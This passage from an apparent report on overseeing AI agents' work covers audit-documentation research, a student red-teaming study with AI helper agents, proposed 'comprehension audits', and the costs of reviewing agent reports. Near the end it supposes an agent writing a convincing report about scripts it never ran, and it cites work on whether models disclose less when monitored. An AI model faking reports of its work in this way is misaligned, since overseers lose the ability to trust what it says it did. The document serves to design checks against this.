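The trial should compare readers who get the record with readers who get no record and readers who get the raw transcript. If a reader with no record can answer a question correctly, the question tests general knowledge. The comparison with transcript readers, under the same time limit, would show whether the report was worth writing. Two people should answer from each record separately, because a single reader may be unusually good or careless. Bodkin and colleagues address a similar problem in their planned trial by having auditors first grade separately, with a target of then agreeing on at least 90% of ratings.

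Xu and colleagues ran part of this trial by having a language model answer questions from agents' reports. But they drew their questions from facts in each record, whereas a trial of the audit standard would use the same questions every time, including who did the work and how much they examined. It would also need human readers, since people have to rely on the reports.

A reader might answer every question about a report correctly and still accept a bad conclusion. To test whether understanding helps readers detect errors, a researcher could plant a mistake in half of the reports and ask each reader whether the conclusion holds.

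### Whether better records help audit reviewers

Accounting researchers have studied a related question for more than 20 years by giving auditors the same case and changing how they write it up. Agoglia, Kida and Hanno (2003), in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees*, used a case based on a real company that had experienced fraud. Auditors judged how well the company's control environment, which includes management's general attitude to controls, would prevent fraud. They justified their judgement in one of three kinds of memo:

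- a supporting memo, which gives the evidence for the auditor's conclusion
- a balanced memo, which gives the important evidence on both sides
- a component memo, which gives the important evidence on both sides for each part of the control environment

The component memo looks the most thorough, but the auditors who wrote it rated the controls as more likely to prevent fraud than the other auditors did, even though the company was modelled on one where the controls had failed to prevent it. The form of the memo also affected the judgements of the auditors who reviewed it. The researchers' explanation is that a company can have more strengths than weaknesses even when fraud is present, so auditors who have to list evidence for every part list many more strengths, and the few weaknesses seem less important.

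This result suggests that a longer record is not necessarily safer. Most of what an agent does on a typical task works, so a report that describes every step in the same detail will consist mainly of successes. A Gridlib report with a line for each of the 177 clean passes would be more complete than the rewritten version, but a reader could easily pay less attention to the three failures. The rewritten report puts the failures in its conclusion and lists the passes in an attachment. The 2003 experiment suggests that this order is sensible, although it did not test it.

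In a follow-up study, *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors' Ability*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis looked at whether more experienced reviewers correct more of a writer's mistakes. They paired each auditor who wrote up the case with another who reviewed the write-up, and both rated how likely each of ten fraud risk factors was to be a problem at the company. The writers of component memos were again worse at identifying weaknesses. Reviewers with more experience of assessing fraud risk corrected more of this shortfall than reviewers with less. The researchers had predicted this difference because they expected reviewers to start from the writer's assessment and adjust it, often by too little, and inexperienced reviewers to adjust it less.

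Experienced reviewers are therefore better at finding errors, but their skill makes them a poor choice for testing a record. An engineer who has upgraded Gridlib five times may fill the gaps in a bad report from her own knowledge without noticing them. A company should have someone of ordinary competence test the record and, when the decision matters, also have its most experienced person look for mistakes.

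The format of a review matters too. In *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007) compared in-person review with remote electronic review. Documentation was generally of lower quality when the review was electronic. Reviewers did not recognise this or compensate for it, so their own judgements were worse. The published version, *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments*, reports more cautiously that electronic reviewers generally had more weak documentation to recognise and correct for, and that their judgements were often worse.

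People nearly always review an agent's report electronically, often with nobody to question except the agent. In the audit study, the form of review that writers expected influenced their documentation, which in turn influenced the reviewer's judgement. It would be easy to test whether agents also write better reports when they are told that an engineer will question the result. The effect may be small, since Gema and colleagues found that telling models someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference to what they disclosed.

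Documentation can also change readers' opinion of work they have not checked. *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality* reports an experiment in which legal professionals judged an audit that had turned up inconsistent evidence. When the rules required auditors to document how they investigated such evidence, investigating it improved the professionals' opinion of the audit only if the auditors had documented the investigation. This is a reasonable way to judge compliance, but it means the professionals' opinion depended on the documentation, which an agent can make convincing with almost no effort.

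All these experiments involve human writers, and most measure the quality of a risk assessment, so they don't show how often a reviewer would catch a false statement. They are good evidence that the form of a record affects reviewers, and that reviewers don't fully correct for its weaknesses. They give little support to the idea that more documentation helps reviewers find more errors.

### Checking an assessment that an AI system has already made

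*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a September 2026 study, observed people working with AI-written assessments. Its 71 auditors were students in one university course. Most were new to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave. They looked for failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with help from AI agents. One agent suggested messages to try. Another, the detector, read the conversation and labelled any failure with a type and a severity. A third drafted the report.

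With this help, the average share of messages that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the students decided what counted as a failure, and in the assisted sessions they did so after seeing the detector's labels, so some of the increase may come from a change in their judgement. They also rated 43% of the assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones.

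The students submitted 150 of the 160 agent-drafted reports without any edits. When the detector reported a failure, the students' label for the type of failure matched the detector's 96% of the time. One student explained that when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

This looks like over-reliance, but the study can't establish that, because nobody independently checked which of the detector's labels were wrong. The detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, but the students' final judgements counted only 51 as successful attacks. They must often have kept the detector's label without accepting that the chatbot had really failed. If so, the 96% reflects both trust in the agent's judgement and the fact that the agent had already filled in the form.

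The researchers also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online retailers, and had them work with the students' records. The practitioners needed different things from the records. One looked first at privacy, fairness and policy failures, which her team would escalate however rare they were. Another started with the most frequent type of failure and asked whether the chatbot was at fault or a separate filter was missing. A third looked first at the most severe failures. One wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair to see whether it still worked. A standard report can cover the basic questions for all of them, but each would also need access to the underlying evidence.

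The practitioners were wary of the auditing agents. One warned that the messages the agents suggest can "converge upon averages", so repeated audits would keep testing the same few things. Some pointed out that a model may reproduce its own blind spots when it audits another model. They wanted to know when someone had last updated the agent's list of attacks, which is a fair question about any model that reviews reports.

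Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which showed that explanations may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on AI. They add that a fluent explanation may be especially persuasive when it uses the vocabulary of an official standard. An agent's report with headings such as "nature, timing and extent" could persuade an auditor in this way.

Mishra and colleagues propose an experiment, which they have not run, comparing three kinds of report. The first would give only a verdict, the second would add an explanation, and the third would link the verdict to the evidence the agent collected. They would measure how often reviewers rejected incorrect findings, how often reviewers could reproduce genuine ones, and how much effort the review took. They would also take reviewers' expertise into account, because a detailed log that helps a specialist may only burden someone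 else.

The same design would suit the Gridlib report if some versions contained false claims. The important measure would be the gap between reviewers' acceptance rates for true and false reports. If an explanation raised acceptance of true reports from 70% to 90% and of false reports from 50% to 70%, reviewers would be more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. Linked evidence would justify the extra length if it lowered acceptance of false reports without lowering acceptance of true reports by as much.

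### Questioning the people responsible

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues published a proposal for a "comprehension audit" at companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, where AI now writes most of the code. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research to find out whether those people understand it, rather than check whether an outsider can understand the record.

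The auditors choose a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the way a company trains its models. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the people who did the work. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the answers. In the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, those present explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI tools to find and display things but not to produce answers. They have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

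At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but no single person has to know everything. The standard is highest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process. For results and their analysis, the auditors expect good familiarity and appropriate care. They don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. Like the audit documentation rule, the scheme treats understanding as separate from correctness, so an error of scientific judgement does not count as a failure to understand.

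The auditors give one of three grades:

| Grade | When the auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can adequately answer on every aspect examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a noncritical part, or arose because a key person left | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | The team does not understand an important part or concept | The company pauses releases that depend on the work until the team closes the gap |

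A team can appeal to a review board. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. The auditors could notice a general decline without examining everything. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

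Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on code review in public AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. Reviewers other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests in which the researchers detected no AI use. The rate was usually somewhat lower where they detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted every contributor equally. The share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half to less than 30% for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of changes.

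Comments declined more sharply. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their early 2024 level in pull requests with detected AI use, and to 46% in the others. The researchers took this as a sign of reduced attention. But regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. So reviewers may be doing roughly as much work as before, spread over more code. That would still mean less scrutiny of each line, but it doesn't show that reviewers have become less careful. The number of comments is also only a rough guide to understanding, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it.

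Under the American audit standard, an oral explanation alone cannot prove that an auditor did the work. Comprehension audits mostly don't conflict with this rule, because they test whether the person approving the work understands it, rather than whether it was done. If Okafor tells an auditor that the agent ran 180 scripts, her statement is poor evidence that it did, and the machine logs are much better. But her answers are direct evidence of whether she understands what she is about to approve. Even a very well-written report can't provide that evidence, because she could approve it without opening it.

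The two methods also have different weaknesses. A written record remains useful after everyone has left, which was one reason for the PCAOB's rule. Under the comprehension-audit proposal, people who take over a departed colleague's work on an important system would have about two months to regain the lost understanding, and without a good record they might have to reconstruct it. But reviewers can't question a record about something its writer didn't anticipate. In one of the proposal's fictional examples, a team answers well about the general design, and only a follow-up question reveals what it doesn't understand.

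Audit research gives some support to meeting in person. According to Agoglia, Brazel and colleagues (2010), earlier studies found that discussing the work in person during review makes audits more effective, while electronic review may be more efficient. But University of Alabama's *Overreliance on electronic communication leads to inaccurate financial statements, research shows* describes research in which auditors questioning clients became more sceptical when they noticed signs that people associate with deception, such as slow answers and less eye contact. An engineer who understands the work may show the same signs because they are nervous or speaking a second language. Bodkin and colleagues ask auditors to allow for this, and the minutes of the meeting would let a review board check whether the answers were adequate.

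Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company, and a first trial might be hard to interpret. Finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at detecting gaps. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their planned trial could not distinguish between the two. An organisation could reduce the uncertainty by including a few people who had seen only a summary of the work, without telling the auditors who they were. If these people passed too, the questions were too easy.

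For an ordinary delegated task, a company could use the same idea without the formal procedures. Before Okafor approves the Gridlib upgrade, Lind could ask her what will happen on Monday to the 60 scripts that the agent could not run. If she doesn't know about them, she hasn't understood the report, and he should find out whether the problem was in the report or in her reading of it.

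## What would it cost to meet the test?

Producing and storing an agent's record costs money, and reading it takes reviewers' time. Checking also delays some work and discourages managers from delegating other work at all. For a task like the Gridlib check, writing the report and storing the text would cost a few dollars. Reading costs much more, and the people who do it are often not the people who gain from using the agent.

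### A budget for one task

The following budget covers the check of 1,240 scripts. Every input is an assumption chosen for illustration:

- The transcript contains 600,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. A token is about 0.75 words.
- The report is 900 words long, not counting attachments.
- A person reads 240 words a minute.
- The reviewer follows ten links from the report to its evidence and spends 3 minutes on each.
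- The reviewer's time costs the company $100 an hour.
- The model costs $5 per million tokens it reads and $25 per million it writes.
- To produce the report, the model reads the transcript once and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, then the report itself.

The transcript is about 450,000 words, which would take a person about 31 hours to read. Reading the report takes about 4 minutes, and following its links adds 30 minutes. Having the model read the transcript costs $3.00, and having it write its reasoning and the report costs $0.28.

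| Item | One task | 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the report | $3.28 | $164 |
| Reading the report | 4 minutes ($7) | 3.3 hours ($333) |
| Reading the report and following ten links | 34 minutes ($57) | 28 hours ($2,833) |
| Reading the whole transcript | 31 hours ($3,125) | 1,563 hours ($156,250) |

At 50 such tasks a day, the company would need three or four full-time engineers to read the reports and follow the links, compared with 195 to read the transcripts.

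The result doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions. If the model cost ten times as much, writing the report would cost $33, which is still less than the cost of the reviewer's time. An engineer would skim repetitive output and slow down for unfamiliar code, but even at four times the assumed speed, reading the transcript would take a full working day. The time needed to check each link is the least certain input. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a search found nothing, but may need half an hour to understand why a script failed.

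Figures from one company suggest that the assumed cost of writing is realistic. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose developers each used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted about 44 pull requests in April 2026. The agent therefore cost roughly $19 per pull request, and a $3 report would add about a sixth to that.

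Storing the text is even cheaper. At four characters a token, the transcript takes up about 2.4 megabytes. An independent ledger of the kind Dai and colleagues tested would bring the total to about 9 megabytes. With 50 tasks a day, 250 working days a year and the seven-year retention period from auditing, the company would eventually hold about 800 gigabytes. At an assumed 3 cents per gigabyte a month, that costs $24 a month.

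A reviewer needs a copy of the company's data to rerun the scripts, and that copy can cost far more to store than the text. If each copy is 200 gigabytes and the company keeps one for every working day, storage will cost $1,500 a month by the end of the first year and $10,500 a month after seven years. The company could instead keep the text for seven years and each data copy for a month. Storing the copies would then cost about $126 a month, but reviewers would have only a month to rerun the scripts.

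### Who pays for the reading

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average developer's output rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

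Reviewers did not examine all the extra work. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment grew by about two-thirds, and the number without one roughly quadrupled.

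Reading less of the agents' work may have done little harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is the best evidence that a company can review less without an immediate drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which paid for unlimited AI use.

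Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 8 hours a week each, the budget's 28 hours of checking a day would use up all the review time of about 18 developers.

Of the developers who could compare reviewing before and after AI-assisted coding arrived, 56% told Newman and colleagues that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier. Most thought AI had made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it for review did not find the volume easier to manage. This may be because developers with the most to review are the most likely to turn to AI. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong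 feelings about review.

One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". The imbalance can be worse in public software projects, where an outsider can submit an agent's work and leave the maintainers to read it. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests and low-effort AI submissions from newcomers.

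In the Gridlib example, Dana Okafor gains from delegating the task, while Tomas Lind loses 34 minutes. If his lost time doesn't affect her, she has little reason to ask for a clearer report or to check it before he does. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated moving review work to authors and their tools among the most helpful remedies. Okafor would do this by following some of the links in the agent's report and fixing obvious gaps before sending it to Lind.

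### Work that waits or is never delegated

Review also delays finished work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with reviewer comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more work bypassed this kind of review.

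Review delays the people waiting for the work. If Lind takes three days to get to the Gridlib report, the upgrade is three days late, even though reading the report takes half an hour.

Some tasks may not be worth delegating if someone has to check the work thoroughly. If Okafor could do a job herself in 25 minutes, using an agent whose work takes 34 minutes to check saves no time. She might do the job herself, or use the agent anyway and skip the check. Companies rarely record the tasks they decide not to delegate, so this effect is very hard to measure.

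The cost of documenting the work should be counted separately from the cost of gathering better evidence. The agent's report can pass the test while admitting that the agent did not investigate the three failures. Running those scripts repeatedly to find the cause would count as a cost of evidence. In practice, a clear record will probably lead to some spending on evidence, because a manager who learns that 60 scripts are untested may well want someone to test them.

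### How audit rules limit the burden

Auditors don't have to document everything in the same detail. Paragraph 7 of the PCAOB's AS 1215 lists five factors that determine how much documentation is adequate. In its background to the standard, the Board wrote that it wanted auditors to consider the need for documentation "in light of time and cost considerations". Reviewers should apply the same five factors when they evaluate the working papers, and so demand less for a low-risk item than for a high-risk one.

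The factors suit agents' work well, as two hypothetical tasks show. In one, an agent converts 60 dates in a staff holiday calendar from American to British format and keeps the old file. In the other, an agent decides which of 25 recent changes to suppliers' bank details are genuine before the company pays out $2 million.

| Factor | Calendar | Bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the procedure | A program applies one rule to every date | The agent compares records and reads correspondence |
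| Risk of a material error | Someone may take the wrong day off | The company may pay a thief |
| Extent of judgement | None, if all the dates use one format | A lot, because a forged request can look genuine |
| Significance of the evidence | Low, because little depends on it | High, because this may be the last check before payment |
| Whether the conclusion is clear from the results | Yes, anyone can compare the two files | No, the agent must explain why it accepted each change |

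For the calendar, the agent could write, "Converted all 60 dates in the staff calendar to day-first format on 7 October; the old version is in file 1", and refer to its standard configuration. A competent reader could understand the work from this. But if some staff had already entered dates in British format, 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March. The agent would then have to use judgement, and its report should list the dates it was unsure about.

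For the bank details, the agent should list all 25 changes, with the evidence for each, how it confirmed each change and any signs of fraud. "The supplier confirmed the change" would not be enough, because the agent might have written to an address that a thief supplied. The factors therefore change how much detail a reader needs, but the experienced-reviewer test stays the same.

The international standard adds a further factor, the audit methodology and tools used. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1111 Nature, purpose, and extent of audit documentation* reproduces Canada's version, which includes this factor. By analogy, a report should explain more about a tool built for one task than about one the company uses every day.

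Central documentation saves reviewers relatively little time. Suppose a standard description of the agent's model, tools and settings takes 300 words. If 50 reports a day refer to a central copy instead of repeating it, reviewers have 15,000 fewer words to read, which saves them about an hour a day. That is useful, but small beside the 25 hours they would spend following links. The main advantage may be that the description has to be checked and corrected in only one place.

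The FRC warns in its 2025 guidance on AI tools that over-documentation can "divert time and resource" from work that would improve audit quality more. For agent reports, the scarcest resource is the reviewer's attention. If Lind spends 20 minutes reading about software he already knows, he has less time to investigate the three failures.

Flexible rules do not always produce shorter files for small audits. The FRC's *SME Audit Market Study* (2026) reports that some people in the British market believed supervisors put compliance and "exhaustive documentation" ahead of auditors' judgement, and that some firms feared inspectors would penalise auditors who scaled their work down. ACCA's *Enhancing efficiency and proportionality in SME audits* describes a similar complaint, that extensive procedures often increased costs and paperwork for small businesses.

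In March 2026, the FRC published Practice Note 28, its guidance on smaller audits. The FRC's *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2026) explains that auditors may document some matters briefly if they do not increase the risk of error. The FRC also removed or changed wording that could imply excessive documentation. It expects the guidance to save time and money but does not estimate how much, and it acknowledges that guidance alone may not significantly affect the cost of audits.

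No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of audit hours or fees spent on documentation. The FRC's market study puts the average fee for a small or medium-sized company at £21,200 in 2024 but does not break it down. In its survey, 52% of these companies thought the legal requirements for audits caused excessive costs, although they generally considered their own fees fair. The cost of documentation would be hard to separate anyway, because auditors write much of it while they do the work.

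A company that uses agents could repeat the experience of small audits. If it allows short reports for low-risk tasks but blames the first employee whose short report missed something, staff will soon ask for long reports on everything.

### Whether routine work justifies the cost

The case against applying the test to routine work is that careful reading can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a report hides a serious error, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of reading. Reading is worthwhile if

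*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

The budget puts the cost of reading the report and following ten links at $57. This estimate assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors. If an error would cost $20,000, the check pays for itself when more than about 0.6% of reports contain an error. If an error would cost $1,000, the threshold is 11%. If an error would cost $100, the check never pays for itself, because it would prevent an average loss of only $50 even if every report were wrong.

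This is a strong reason not to read every report closely, but only a weak reason not to write them. A routine task usually has a short transcript, so its report costs even less than $3 to write. The company can decide later which reports to read. If something goes wrong with the calendar, someone can look up what the agent did, even if nobody read the report at the time.

A company can also check a random sample. Suppose reviewers fully check five of the 50 reports each day, which takes just under three hours. If 10% of all reports have a serious fault and the reviewers recognise every one they see, they have a 41% chance of finding at least one in a day and a 93% chance in a five-day week. The company would then know it has a problem, but most of the faulty reports would still get through. Sampling therefore suits tasks whose errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, and would be a poor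 way to check payments to suppliers.

### Whether agents make documentation cheap

Agents largely remove the expense of writing that worried commenters on the PCAOB's 2003 proposal. An engineer who needed two hours to write the Gridlib report would cost $200 at the assumed rate, compared with about $3 for the agent. The agent can also attach the results for all 1,240 scripts, which few people would want to compile by hand.

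The record may also save money later. An article in the Journal of Accountancy argues that good documentation keeps the next year's team from starting from scratch and reduces time spent answering reviewers' questions. ICAEW advises auditors that a little time spent on documentation can reduce the risk and cost of legal claims. Both points are plausible, but neither comes with an estimate of the savings. In the Gridlib example, the next engineer to upgrade the library would already know which 60 scripts need credentials and could arrange access in advance.

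Cheap writing may make reports more expensive to read, because agents can easily make them longer. Another 240 words would cost less than a cent for the agent to write but $1.67 in a reviewer's time. Human writers have a reason to stop because writing takes effort, which an agent lacks unless someone sets a limit. A company should therefore probably restrict the length of the main report and put the lists in attachments.

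Agents can also produce convincing working papers with little behind them. From the task instructions alone, a model could write 900 plausible words about the Gridlib scripts for about 3 cents, without running any of them. Newman and colleagues found a possible sign of this in code review. Among the developers they asked, 47% said missing context in pull request descriptions had become less common, while 20% said it had become more common. But 49% said authors now failed to explain or justify a change more often, while 26% said less often. These are impressions from one company, but they suggest that written explanations can improve while the people submitting them understand less.

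If an agent did none of the work it reported, a reviewer can find out by checking one of the report's ten links at random. Any link to an independent record, such as the machines' log, should show that the work wasn't done. The check takes about 3 minutes on top of the 4 for reading the report, so reviewing 50 tasks a day would take just under six hours.

Spot checks are more likely to miss false claims when there are only a few. If three of the ten linked claims are false, a reviewer who checks three links at random has a 71% chance of checking at least one false claim. If only one is false, the chance is 30%. The reviewer should follow every link for the bank details, because one false claim there could send money to a thief.
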